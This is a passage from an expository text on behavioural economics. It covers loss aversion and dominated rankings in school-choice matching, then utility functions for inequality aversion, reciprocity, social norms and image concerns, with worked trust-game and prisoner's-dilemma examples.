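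### Which misreports the theory allows

Loss aversion can't explain every strange list. Meisner and von Wangenheim prove that a loss-averse applicant can strictly prefer only lists of a certain shape. The schools she likes better than the one she puts first must appear in reverse order of preference, and the schools she likes less must appear in their true order. If her true ranking is A, B, C, D, she might submit C, B, A, D, but never A, C, B, D. An applicant who would give up some chance at B for a better chance at C, just to make the result more predictable, should be even more willing to give up some chance at A for C, so she would put C above A as well. With four schools, eight of the 24 possible orders have this shape.

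So she never leaves off a school she would like while listing one she likes more. The two versions disagree here too. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin treat each school as a separate thing to gain or lose, and in their model a very loss-averse applicant may list only her favourite and leave off a safe second choice. Data on which schools people drop could show which version is right.

Field data can't easily show why people misreport, since weaker applicants have worse chances and may also understand the rules less well. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin therefore reanalysed an experiment by Li, in which 72 people played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each round had four cash prizes worth between $0 and $1.25. Each player learned her priority score, from 1 to 10, and then ranked the prizes. Starting with the highest scorer, each player received the prize she had ranked highest among those still available.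 Nobody could earn more by ranking a smaller prize above a larger one.

Players failed to rank the prizes by value in 29 per cent of the 720 lists. The average misreport cost 21 cents, about a third of typical earnings in a round. Of the players with the highest score, 91 per cent ranked the prizes by value, compared with 61 per cent of those with the lowest. The lowest scorers put the smallest prize first in 21 per cent of their lists.

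To estimate *λ*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin assumed that people usually choose the list with the highest utility but sometimes make errors, and that errors are rarer when they lose more utility. With *λ* = 1, the model describes someone who maximises money but occasionally makes errors. The best-fitting value was *λ* = 1.98, with a standard error of 0.18, and it made the observed choices more than ten million times as likely as *λ* = 1 did. In a separate one-shot version with 192 people and stakes twelve times as high, the estimate was 2.18.

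This is strong evidence that the errors were not random, but weaker evidence that people misreported on purpose. Because all the prizes were money, a player in this experiment prefers a misreport only if her *λ* is above 3. At *λ* = 2 the honest list is still best, and misreports in the model are mistakes that lose her less utility because of loss aversion.

The claim about intention therefore depends on how much people differ. Among the 44 players who misreported at least once, the estimated distribution of *λ* had a mean of 2.71 and a standard deviation of 2.51. If the distribution is normal, as assumed in the estimation, about 45 per cent of those players have a *λ* above 3, or a little more than a quarter of everyone in the experiment. Ten choices per person is little data, however, and the individual estimates ranged from about −21 to 12.5. In the one-shot version, 12 of the 13 people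 with the lowest score ranked the prizes honestly, although loss aversion predicts that they would misreport most.

Meisner and von Wangenheim found that 87.5 per cent of the same 720 lists had a shape that their theorem allows. This figure overstates the theory's success, because 71 per cent of the lists were honest and the theorem allows every honest list. Among the misreports, about 57 per cent had an allowed shape, compared with the 30 per cent or so expected if people had picked misreports at random. The theory does clearly better than chance, but it leaves about 43 per cent of the misreports unexplained.

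### Rival explanations

The obvious rival explanation is that people don't realize that honest ranking is safe. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) found that many people could learn how the procedure works, and even calculate who would get which place, without understanding this. People understood it much better from a description that focused on the property itself, in terms of a menu of available places. Someone who can work through the procedure correctly may therefore still make a mistake about how to rank.

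Li also ran a version in which players took turns to choose from the remaining prizes. The share of games that didn't end in the dominant-strategy outcome fell from 36 per cent to 7 per cent. Li attributes the drop to the fact that choosing in turn requires less reasoning. But loss aversion predicts the same drop, because a player who can see which prizes are left has no hopes that could be disappointed, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

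Confusion with a first-come, first-served procedure cannot explain the 34 per cent of misreports in Li's experiment that put the smallest prize first. In that kind of procedure, early applications win places for good, so it makes sense to put a realistic choice first. People who had it in mind might start with the prize they expected to get, but they would have no reason to start with the smallest. The share of misreports that did so was just as high when the smallest prize was $0. A player who misread the ranking scale might also put the smallest prize first, but he would presumably do so whatever his score, and these lists were far more common at low scores.

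Wrong beliefs could also explain dominated choices. An applicant who is far too pessimistic may think she has no chance at the top school and not bother to list it. But pessimism only makes listing the school look pointless, not harmful, so on its own it explains carelessness better than deliberate avoidance. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness* reports that correcting the overconfidence of lower-ranked students often led them to submit more dominated rankings. If they had understood the rules and cared only about their placement, the correction should have made no difference. Meisner and von Wangenheim's model predicts this increase, because applicants with lower hopes have more reason to avoid disappointment. A rule of thumb such as "aim for what you can get" also predicts it, and *Beyond Strategy-Proofness* favours this explanation.

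Under both of those rival explanations, people have misjudged the situation. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, found an odder pattern when they had students play a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and sometimes told them what the other player had chosen. Only 3 per cent cooperated when told that the other player had defected, and 16 per cent when told that he had cooperated, but 37 per cent cooperated when they didn't know.

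The guilt-prone player in the table can't behave like this. She might cooperate because she expects the other player to, but then she would also cooperate on learning that he had. If someone's utility depends only on what the two players do, and she prefers to defect whether the other player has cooperated or defected, she should also prefer to defect when she doesn't know which he has done. The first two figures add up to 19 per cent, so at most that share of people should have cooperated under uncertainty, but about twice as many did.

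Shafir and Tversky suggest that people act as if their own choice could influence the other player's, even if they don't really believe it. Suppose a player feels that the other player will match her choice with probability *r*. With Camerer's payoffs, cooperating is then worth 3*r* and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), so she cooperates if *r* is above 5/7. Once she knows the other player's choice, there is nothing left to influence, so she defects. On this account, she may care only about money but violate the other assumption in Camerer's pair, that people obey dominance.

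A forum essay, *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, defends a related kind of reasoning using a version of Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a being that can predict him perfectly will rescue him only if it foresees that he will pay one cent afterwards. Paying brings him no further benefit once he is safe, but every survivor pays because the being rescues only people who would.

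One explanation in the essay is that the survivor might have an unusual utility function that puts weight on the rescuer's getting the money. Another is that he might care only about himself but follow a decision rule that can recommend an act whose benefit lies in the past. According to the essay, the two are observationally equivalent, but the second is preferable because it doesn't have to assume that the survivor cares about the rescuer. The essay extends the argument to the prisoner's dilemma, where people who seem to care about their accomplices may instead have inherited a decision rule that does well in such situations.

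One reader replied that standard theory can handle a more realistic case, in which a human driver finds the traveller, asks him to promise payment, and judges from his face whether he means it. If evolution has made people bad liars who dislike breaking promises, the traveller promises, the driver believes him, and the traveller later pays because breaking his word would feel worse than losing the money. He follows the ordinary decision rule, with a term added to his utility function for his dislike of breaking promises.

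The explanations predict the same choice in the original story, but they can predict different choices in other cases. Suppose the traveller promises to pay and then learns that the driver would have rescued him anyway. A dislike of breaking promises still gives him a reason to pay, but a rule that favours being the sort of person who gets rescued seems to give him none. If he instead made no promise, but the driver had correctly judged him to be someone who pays, the rule gives him a reason to pay and the dislike of breaking promises does not. Experimenters could test versions of both cases with small sums of money.

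### When an unusual utility function is a fair explanation

An obvious objection to all these utility functions is that we can explain any behaviour by assuming that the person preferred it. If an applicant leaves a school off her list, we can assume she prefers short lists. Another forum essay, *Morality is not about willpower*, accepts this point. It says that we can construct a utility function for any observed behaviour, however the brain produces it, and make it fit as closely as we like by adding parameters. The essay regards the function as a summary of behaviour that also predicts it, but the function can predict behaviour only if the modeller stops adding parameters at some point.

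In the discussion of the hitchhiker, one reader defined utility as whatever a person's decisions maximise. Another objected that defining something doesn't guarantee that it exists. The objection seems right, because the definition leaves open whether people maximise anything. The disjunction experiments suggest that sometimes they don't, or at least that what they maximise depends on more than what the players do. A modeller could still account for this by adding a term for the pleasure of trusting someone whose choice is unknown.

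In school choice, several motives could explain why an applicant leaves a top school off her list. Besides disappointment, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin mention applicants who want to leave funding for others, to look generous or wealthy, or to avoid finding out that a good school would have rejected them. *Modeling reputation-based behavioral biases in school choice* (2024) builds its model on the fear of rejection itself, as opposed to the disappointment of not attending. These explanations make different predictions in other cases. Where schools publish their admission cut-offs, for example, an applicant will learn whether she would have got in even if she never applied, so wanting to avoid that knowledge gives her no reason to leave the school off.

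An unusual utility function is a fair explanation if data could show it to be wrong. One way to allow for this is to set its parameters using data from other settings. Meisner and von Wangenheim cite a review of more than 600 estimates of loss aversion in which the average *λ* was between 1.8 and 2.1, and about 38 per cent of the estimates were above 2. Loss aversion of that size could lead a fair number of applicants to leave schools off their lists under Meisner and von Wangenheim's formula, but few under Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin's, which needs a *λ* above 3. Chapman and colleagues also found widespread loss tolerance in a representative sample, which makes it harder to assume that nearly everyone is strongly loss averse.

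The function should also predict choices in new cases, preferably ones where competing functions predict something else. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin propose lowering the chance of winning funding while raising the amount, so that the average gain stays the same. This should not affect choices if people misreport only when a mistake loses them little on average, but more people should avoid the funded place if they fear disappointment.

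They also report an experiment by Sonsino, unrelated to schools, in which people said how much they would pay for each of two gift certificates and for a lottery between them. In 12 per cent of cases, people valued the lottery below the worse certificate. This happened about 20 per cent of the time when the chance of the better certificate was between 10 and 30 per cent, but only about 4 per cent when it was 80 or 90 per cent. Aversion to disappointment fits that pattern well.

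Finally, the function has to rule out some choices. A taste for short lists rules out nothing unless we specify how strong it is, whereas Meisner and von Wangenheim's theorem rules out two thirds of the possible rankings of four schools. People's reactions can also help us judge whether a choice reflects a taste. Those who chose the dominated pair in Tversky and Kahneman's concurrent gambles dropped it when they saw the gambles added together, so it would be unreasonable to say they had a taste for it. By contrast, some applicants who ranked the unfunded place first confirmed their ranking after seeing a pop-up message that questioned it.

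*Deferred Acceptance with News Utility* (Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues, 2022) is the best attempt to meet all these demands at once. Before collecting any data, they fixed the distribution of loss aversion at an earlier study's estimates. Then 500 people, most of whom had applied through the Israeli matching system for psychology degrees, each faced ten problems with five "schools" worth different amounts of money. The model predicted that nobody would misreport when their chances were good, 12 to 24 per cent would when their chances were middling, and 24 to 31 per cent would when their chances were poor.

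In three versions of the procedure, the actual shares were 19 to 22 per cent, 30 to 37 per cent and 33 to 48 per cent. In a fourth version, the schools made offers and each participant could keep one offer at a time. The model predicts no misreports in this version at any level of loss aversion, because holding an offer involves no risk of disappointment. The share stayed between 16 and 19 per cent whatever participants' chances were. If this version had only been easier to understand, it should also have helped participants with good chances, but it made almost no difference for them. The specific misreports the model predicted were also the common ones.

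In every version and at every level of difficulty, loss aversion still leaves 16 to 22 per cent of choices unexplained. These look much more like confusion or carelessness than a reason to add another term to the utility function. The experiment therefore supports explaining some dominated choices with an unusual utility function and others as ordinary mistakes.

Even a deliberate choice may be a mistake if the applicant mispredicts her own feelings. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin suspect that applicants overestimate how long disappointment will last. The American system that matches medical graduates with hospitals advises applicants to rank programmes in their true order of preference, regardless of their chances. This could be bad advice for a loss-averse applicant who predicts her feelings correctly. But if she expects lasting disappointment and would in fact get over a rejection in a week,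 the advice is good, and the list she submitted is a poor guide to what would have been best for her.

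## Utility functions for reciprocity, for following a norm and for being seen to follow it

If a person cares about more than money, the modeller has to specify what else she cares about in a form that data could contradict. The utility functions economists have proposed differ mainly in what the modeller needs to know to predict a choice. Some require only the payoffs, while others also require the options the person turned down, what she expected to happen, what people around her think is right, or who is watching.

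Most of the comparisons use one trust game. The sender has $10. If she keeps it, the second player, the *trustee*, gets nothing. If she sends it, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee either keeps all $30 or returns $12 and keeps $18. Reciprocating costs him $12 and leaves the sender $2 better off than if she had kept her $10.

### Functions of the payoffs alone

The best-known outcome-based function is Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion. For two players it is

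*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *α* max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − *β* max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

Here *x*ᵢ is the player's own payoff and *x*ⱼ is the other player's. "Max" takes the larger of the two numbers in the brackets, so only one penalty applies at a time. The player loses *α* for each dollar she is behind and *β* for each dollar she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than *α*. With more than two players, she averages the gaps over all the others.

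This function can lead a player to match the other player's move, which looks like reciprocity, although the function has no term for kindness. In the prisoner's dilemma with Camerer's payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5*β*, so she cooperates if *β* is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5*α* and defecting is worth 1, so she defects.

The trustee returns the $12 if 18 − 6*β* is more than 30 − 30*β*, which is true when *β* is above 0.5. But he would also give $12 to a stranger who had never trusted him, if the experimenter gave him the $30 and the same two options. In the ordinary dictator game, each dollar he gives narrows the gap by two dollars, so he gives nothing if *β* is below 0.5 and exactly half if it is above. That fits the peaks at zero and half in the data, but not the gifts in between.

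Some simple choices count against inequality aversion more directly. López-Pérez (2008), in *Aversion to norm-breaking*, describes an experiment by Charness and Grosskopf in which 108 people received 600 pesetas each and chose how much another person would get, from 300 to 1,200. An inequality-averse person should choose 600. Only 10.2 per cent did, and 74.1 per cent chose 1,200. In another experiment, by Charness and Rabin, people could either take $2 and give someone else $8, or leave both with nothing. Everybody took the $2. A responder offered $2 in the ultimatum game has the same two options, but responders reject about half of such offers. Much of what looks like a dislike of having less than someone else therefore seems to be a reaction to the person who made the offer.

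Charness and Rabin's own function gives the other player's payoff a weight that depends on who is ahead:

*U*ᵢ = (1 − *w*)*x*ᵢ + *wx*ⱼ, where *w* = *ρ* if player *i* is ahead and *w* = *σ* if she is behind.

Fehr and Schmidt's two-player function is the special case in which *ρ* = *β* and *σ* = −*α*. The models therefore differ mostly on the sign of *σ*, which determines whether people who are behind want to lower the other person's payoff or are willing to raise it further. When people could choose either 400 pesetas each or 375 for themselves and 750 for someone else, half chose the second option. That option is worth 375 + 375*σ* to the chooser, so choosing it requires a *σ* above 1/15. An inequality-averse person would never choose it.

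Capraro and colleagues report that, across a series of such choices, pure self-interest was consistent with 68 per cent of the data, inequality aversion with 75 per cent, and positive weights on both payoffs with 97 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the last model's advantage, because a model that permits more choices will be consistent with more of them. Still, it is hard to dismiss the evidence that many people will pay a little to make others much richer.

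Neither function can explain, with any choice of weights, the result of an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, which Capraro and Perc (2021) review in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*. Responders were more likely to reject $2 out of $10 when the proposer could have offered an equal split than when his only alternative was to offer nothing, even though each response led to the same payoffs in both cases. Any explanation of the difference must account for what the proposer could have done instead.

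### Kindness, and why it depends on beliefs

Levine's model does this by letting people care about what the other player is like. Each player has a basic level of altruism *a*, which is negative if she is spiteful, and player *i* gives player *j*'s payoff a weight of

(*a*ᵢ + *λa*ⱼ)/(1 + *λ*),

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much she responds to *j*'s altruism. Take a mildly altruistic responder with *a* = 0.2 and *λ* = 1, who concludes from a $2 offer that the proposer's level is −0.8. Her weight on his payoff becomes −0.3, accepting is worth 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.4, and she rejects. The same offer from a random device would tell her nothing about him. The simple spite function in the previous section could not make this distinction.

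*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) bases reciprocity on intentions instead. A player is kind if she means to give the other player more than an *equitable payoff*, halfway between the most and the least she could have given him, leaving out options that would be worse for both. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) adapts this idea to games in which players move in turn. This version is easier to calculate because kindness is the intended payoff minus the equitable one, in dollars.

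How kind the sender is in the trust game depends on her beliefs. If she keeps her $10, the trustee gets nothing. If she sends it, the amount she means to give him depends on what she thinks he will do.

| Chance of a return, in the sender's view | What she expects him to end up with if she sends | Equitable payoff | Kindness of sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 1/2 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
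| 1 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The act is the same in every row, but the less she expects to get back, the kinder it is. If she is sure of a profit, sending money is closer to an investment than to a gift.

The trustee's kindness is simpler, because he moves last. He can give the sender 12 or 0, so the equitable payoff is 6, returning has a kindness of 6, and keeping has a kindness of −6. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model he maximises

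*U* = *x* + *Y* × (how kind he thinks she was) × (how kind he is to her),

where *x* is his payoff and *Y* measures how much reciprocity matters to him. Two positive numbers multiply to a positive number, and so do two negative ones, so he gains by repaying kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness.

Let *Y* be 0.1. If he thinks the sender expected nothing back, returning is worth 18 + 0.1 × 15 × 6 = 27 and keeping is worth 30 − 9 = 21, so he returns the money. If he thinks she was sure of getting it back, returning is worth 18 + 0.1 × 9 × 6 = 23.4 and keeping is worth 30 − 5.4 = 24.6, so he keeps it. Only his belief about her belief differs between the two cases, so his behaviour will look inconsistent to a modeller who leaves that belief out.

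Rabin gives an example of reciprocal preferences that an ordinary utility function can't represent. Suppose a couple would rather go out together than apart, but he prefers the opera and she prefers the boxing. If he thinks she is going to the boxing because she expects him there, he wants to join her. If he thinks she is going even though she expects him at the opera, he may feel that she is spoiling the evening on purpose and go to the opera out of spite. She goes to the boxing in both cases, but he strictly prefers the boxing in the first and the opera in the second, so no fixed utilities for the four combinations of actions can represent both preferences. Theorists call games in which utilities depend on beliefs as well as actions *psychological games*.

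To make predictions, these models usually assume an equilibrium in which everybody's beliefs are correct. The trustee with *Y* = 0.1 would keep the money if the sender were sure he would return it, and return it if she were sure he would keep it. In equilibrium he therefore returns it with probability 5/6, which makes her just kind enough to leave him indifferent between returning and keeping it. A trustee with *Y* above 1/9 always returns it, and one with *Y* below 1/15 never does.

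### What the reciprocity models get wrong

Rabin's utility function is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *f*ⱼ(1 + *f*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is player *i*'s kindness to *j*, and *f*ⱼ is how kind *i* believes *j* to be. Rabin divides each kindness by the range of payoffs that the player could have given, so it always lies between −1 and 1/2 however much money is involved. Money therefore wins when the stakes are high. If we multiply Camerer's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by *X*, a player who expects mutual cooperation gets 3*X* + 0.75 from cooperating and 5*X* + 0.25 from defecting, so cooperation survives only if *X* is below 1/4. Rabin's intuition is that most people would reject 10 cents out of a dollar, but very few would reject a million dollars out of ten million.

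Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger don't divide by the range, and their model implies the opposite. If all the payoffs in the trust game double, the cost of returning the money doubles, but the product of the two kindnesses quadruples. The smallest *Y* at which a trustee returns the money therefore halves. For this reason, researchers should not apply an estimate of *Y* from a ten-dollar experiment to decisions about a mortgage.

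Rabin's model has no equilibrium in which the sender always trusts and the trustee always repays, although most people would call that reciprocity. Isoni and Sugden call this the Paradox of Trust. If the sender expects the trustee to repay her, keeping her $10 would be worse for both of them than sending it, so the model leaves that option out when calculating the equitable payoff. That payoff becomes $18, exactly what she means to give him. Her kindness is therefore zero, he has nothing to repay, and he keeps the $30. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model avoids the paradox in this game because it treats keeping the $10 as a sensible option whatever the sender expects. But Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, report that their model fails in other, similar games.

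Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger wrote their model to fix a different problem, which arises when one player moves first. Rabin's equilibrium allows the second player to cooperate even after the first has defected, because it doesn't require sensible choices after unexpected moves. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, players reassess each other after every move, so the second player always defects if the first has defected.

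*Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* reports a test of this model in which players also stated their beliefs. About 80 per cent of first movers made the best choice for their own payoff, for reciprocity, or for both, but this figure overstates the support for the theory because it includes people whose choices self-interest alone would explain. The remaining first movers were almost always kinder than the theory allows. Second movers' choices were in line with the theory.

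Those unexplained kind players are a reminder of what pure reciprocity leaves out. A recipient in the dictator game does nothing, so he is neither kind nor unkind, and in the basic versions of both models the dictator gives him nothing. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, therefore combine intentions with a concern for outcomes. In simplified notation, their function is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *R* × *θ* × *Δ* × *s*,

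with the last term added up over all of the player's moves. *Δ* is the payoff that the other player meant her to have minus the payoff he meant to have himself, and *s* is how much her response changes his payoff. *R* is the strength of her reciprocity. The factor *θ* is 1 if he clearly had a choice and smaller if he didn't.

This accounts for the experiment with the two kinds of $2 offer. Suppose the proposer expected the responder to accept, so *Δ* = 2 − 8 = −6. Rejecting takes $8 from him, so it is worth *R* × *θ* × 48 to her, while accepting is worth $2. With *R* = 0.06, she rejects when he could have offered half (*θ* = 1), because 2.88 is more than 2. If he had nothing better to offer and *θ* is 0.5, rejecting is worth 1.44, so she accepts. This flexibility requires another parameter, and the modeller must still know what each player thought the other was expecting.

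### Functions with a norm term

A norm term makes it possible to explain much of this behaviour without beliefs about beliefs. The simplest version, which Krupka and Weber among others have used, is

*U* = *x* + *φN*,

where *N* is how socially appropriate the action is, and *φ* is how much the person cares about that. Let *N* run from −1 to 1. If keeping all of $10 rates −1 and an equal split rates 1, a dictator compares 10 − *φ* with 5 + *φ* and prefers the split if *φ* is above 2.5. An analyst can hold *φ* fixed from one context to the next and let only *N* change.

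The danger is that *N* could be adjusted to fit any data, so Krupka and Weber measure it separately. They describe each possible action to people and ask them to rate it on a four-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. Each person earns money if their rating matches the most common one, which gives them a reason to report what others think rather than what would flatter them. Because the ratings don't come from the choices that the function has to explain, they are a much better explanation of those choices than a norm inferred from them.

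This method measures what people think others approve of. Capraro and Perc argue that in anonymous games people mostly follow their *personal norms*, their own view of what is right, and that *N* should measure those instead. Their strongest evidence is that dictators who were told what third parties considered appropriate became more generous only when others would see their choice. If Capraro and Perc are right, part of what looks like a concern for social norms is a concern for image. Experimenters can't pay people for reporting their personal norms accurately, because there is nothing to check the answers against.

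López-Pérez starts from the pain of breaking a norm. Some people are selfish and maximise *x*. The others get

*U* = *x* if they follow the norm, and *U* = *x* − *γr* if they break it,

where *γ* measures how strongly they have internalised the norm and *r* is the number of players who followed it. The norm tells players to aim for the outcome with the largest total payoff minus *δ* times the gap between the richest and the poorest player, with *δ* between 0 and 1. In Camerer's prisoner's dilemma that outcome is mutual cooperation. Someone who expects the other player to cooperate compares 3 with 5 − *γ*, so she cooperates if *γ* is above 2. If she expects him to defect, breaking the norm costs her nothing, because nobody else is following it, so she defects too. López-Pérez later adds anger at people who break the norm, to explain punishment.

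This is a simple way to get conditional cooperation, but two of its predictions look wrong. A small breach of the norm lowers utility as much as a large one, so a dictator gives either half or nothing, and the model can't explain anyone who gives $3 out of $10. The model also leaves out gratitude, so it predicts that a trustee will treat a sender who chose to trust him no better than a passive player, since neither has broken a norm. In Regner's small experiment, however, trusted recipients were much less selfish than dictators who faced the same payoffs, as the reciprocity models predict.

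In Bicchieri's utility function, breaking a norm lowers a person's utility more when it does more harm. The formula is *U* = *x* − *kL*, where *x* is the person's own payoff, *L* is the largest loss that anyone suffers because a player broke the norm, and *k* is how sensitive the person is to that loss. If the norm is an equal split, a dictator who keeps all $10 costs the recipient $5, so she prefers to split if *k* is above 1. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, stress that the second term applies only if the person believes that enough others will follow the norm and that enough others think she ought to. Someone who litters in a filthy street but not in a clean one may therefore have the same *k* in both places.

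### Deriving the norm from the options

None of these functions explains why one outcome is the norm and another isn't. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov complain that this leaves too many "modeler degrees of freedom", much as Stigler and Becker complained about changing tastes. Even measured ratings can vary arbitrarily from one group or setting to the next. Their own theory calculates the norm from the payoffs, in three steps:

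1. For each outcome, take each player in turn and list the other outcomes that would have paid that player more.
2. Add up how much more each of them would have paid. This is the player's dissatisfaction with the outcome.
3. Add up the dissatisfaction of all the players. The outcome with the lowest total is the norm, and appropriateness falls as the total rises.

They apply this to a trust game studied by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith. The first player can end the game with $20 each (treating the payoffs as dollars) or let the second player choose between $25 each and a split that gives the first player $15 and the second $30. At $25 each, neither alternative pays the first player more, and the second gets $5 less than the $30 he could have taken, so the total is 5. If the second player takes the $30, the first gets $5 less than in one alternative and $10 less than in the other, so the total is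 15. At $20 each, the total is 20. The norm is $25 each, which has the lowest total, and taking the $30 raises the total by 10.

Without the first player's move, the second player chooses between the last two outcomes. The totals become 5 and 10, so taking the $30 adds only 5. The breach is less serious, although the payoffs of the two options haven't changed. In the experiment, 65 per cent of second players chose the equal split when the first player had trusted them, compared with 33 per cent when there was no first move. The theory correctly predicts the direction of this difference without referring to kindness or beliefs.

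The theory's prediction depends on how appropriateness is scaled. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov normally rescale it in each game to run from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. On that scale, the difference between the two options is 1.33 in the trust game and 2 in the game without the first move, which would reverse the prediction. They therefore put the two games on a common scale before comparing them. That is reasonable, but it shows that the theory still leaves the modeller some freedom.

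In a standard dictator game, the same calculation makes an equal split the norm because it lies in the middle of the available options, not because it is equal. Adding the option to take money from the recipient moves the middle, so smaller gifts become appropriate. If the recipient needs the money more, so that each dollar is worth *γ* times as much to him as to the dictator, he should get a share of *γ*/(1 + *γ*), or three quarters if *γ* is 3.

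The theory is less decisive when the largest total and the best result for the poorest person conflict. In two three-person tasks designed by Engelmann and Strobel, for example, it favours the largest total if people value each dollar equally, but the poorest person if an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. In two experiments with these tasks, subjects split fairly evenly between the two options, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that subjects valued money in both ways. That may be true, but the theory did not predict the split, since it is consistent with either choice. The explanation would be more convincing if a separate measure of how each person values money predicted their choice.

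The functions so far apply the norm to what a person does once she is in a situation. Ellingsen and Mohlin (2019), in *Decency*, point out that people can also choose their situations. Somebody who gives because she enjoys helping will look for chances to help, whereas somebody who gives from duty may avoid them. Say a dictator would feel guilt equivalent to losing $6 if she kept all $10. She gives away half, because $5 is more than $10 − $6. But if she could pay $1 to leave before the game began, without the recipient ever learning of the game, she would have $9 and no guilt. Some dictators in experiments do pay to leave. An altruist never would, because she could keep $10 in the game and be better off. A norm term can explain why people leave only if the modeller also specifies where the norm applies.

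### Functions with an image term

Levitt and List put norms and observation into one general function:

*U*ᵢ(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*ᵢ(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*ᵢ(*a*, *v*).

The person chooses an action *a*. *W* is the effect on her wealth, which depends on the stakes *v*. *M* is the moral benefit or cost, which depends on the strength *n* of the social norm against the action, the degree of scrutiny *s*, and the stakes, which determine how much harm the action does. More scrutiny raises the moral cost of a selfish act, so people should behave better when watched.

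The function is useful for organising evidence, but it predicts at most the direction of an effect. Higher stakes make a selfish act both more profitable and more harmful, and Levitt and List expect the profit to have the larger effect usually, but not always. Scrutiny also enters through the moral term, so the formula alone doesn't distinguish someone who feels worse about a breach when others see it from someone who only minds being seen.

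Separating the two motives gives sharper predictions. Return to the trustee who can keep $30 or return the favour and keep $18. Suppose that returning it earns him a norm term of 5, plus an image term of 10 if somebody sees, which happens with probability *q*. Returning is then worth 18 + 5 + 10*q* and keeping is worth 30. He returns the favour only if

5 + 10*q* > 12,

so only if *q* is above 0.7. In private, returning is worth 23 and he keeps the money. In public it is worth 33 and he returns it. Even with an even chance of being seen, it is worth only 28, and he still keeps the money. His behaviour changes completely between private and public, but his utility function doesn't change at all.

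One observation in private and one in public would reveal little about the size of either term. Another trustee with no norm term and an image term of 17.1 would also switch at *q* = 0.7. To tell the two trustees apart, an experimenter could lower the cost of returning the favour from $12 to $8. The first trustee would now return it if *q* was above 0.3, and the second only if *q* was above 0.47. Varying both the cost and the chance of being seen therefore allows the experimenter to estimate the two weights separately.

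But why should being seen be worth 10? In *signalling models*, such as Bénabou and Tirole's, the modeller doesn't choose this number freely. People differ in how much they care about doing the right thing, observers can't see this directly, and they infer it from what people do. Bénabou and Tirole's utility function adds together the intrinsic reward of contributing, the material gain or loss, and a reputational payoff that depends on what observers conclude. A simplified version for the trustee's choice is

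*U* = *x* + *t* × (1 if he returns the favour, 0 if not) + *qμE*,

where *t* is his own norm term, *E* is the observers' estimate of *t* after they see his choice, and *μ* is how much he values a higher estimate.

Suppose trustees' norm terms are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and *μ* is 1. If trustees return the favour whenever their norm term is above some cut-off, those who return it have norm terms 10 higher on average than those who don't, whatever the cut-off. Being seen to return the favour is therefore worth 10, as in the example. A trustee returns it if his norm term is above 12 − 10*q*, so 40 per cent of trustees return it in private and 90 per cent in public. The trustee with a norm term of 5 again switches to returning it at *q* = 0.7.

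Deriving the image term also lets us predict when it will shrink. Suppose chance forces trustees to keep the money one time in five, and observers can't tell when this has happened. Keeping the money is then weaker evidence of selfishness, because some of those who keep it would have liked to return it. The image term falls to about 6.5, and the share of trustees willing to return the money in public falls from 90 to about 73 per cent. The trustee with a norm term of 5 now keeps the money even in public. Castillo's experiment had this design, and its results are at least compatible with such a drop. A fixed image term of 10 would not have predicted one.

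Andreoni and Bernheim apply the same idea to dividing a sum of money. A dictator who gives slightly less than half keeps only a little more money but appears to care less about fairness, which leads many people to give exactly half. This would explain the peak at the equal split better than a norm term that rises smoothly with the gift.

Ellingsen and Mohlin note that signalling models need real differences in how much people care about the norm. If every trustee had the same norm term, returning the favour would reveal nothing and earn no esteem. Image can therefore amplify decent behaviour, but it can't be the only reason for it. The models can also have several equilibria, because keeping the money carries more stigma when nearly everybody returns favours than when hardly anybody does. The same preferences may then support different behaviour in two communities, and the utility function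 alone isn't enough to predict which.

### Binmore's objection

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that norms don't belong in the utility function. In his view, they evolved to help people coordinate in games that have more than one equilibrium. For example, drivers in Japan and France all want to avoid crashes. The Japanese drive on the left and the French on the right because their norms differ, not because the Japanese prefer the left.

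Binmore uses repeated games to apply this to reciprocity. Suppose two money-maximisers play Camerer's prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each will defect for ever once the other has defected. A player who defects earns $5 instead of $3 in that round, but only $1 in each later round. If the chance of another round is at least one half, neither player gains by defecting. Many other patterns of behaviour are also equilibria, including constant defection, and a society's norms determine which one people follow. People bring the habits of their repeated dealings into the laboratory, where an anonymous one-shot game is unlike anything they are used to.

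On this account, the trustee returns money out of habit, because doing so usually benefits him, and an economist who adds a norm term to the trustee's utility function mistakes that habit for a preference. Experience should correct the habit. Cooperation in social dilemmas does tend to fall as people play more, but behaviour in the ultimatum game changes much less. Binmore replies that learning in that game could be extremely slow. In one of his simulations of a $40 ultimatum game, players who began with offers of about $33 needed about 6,000 rounds to move far from them, whereas laboratory subjects seldom play more than ten.

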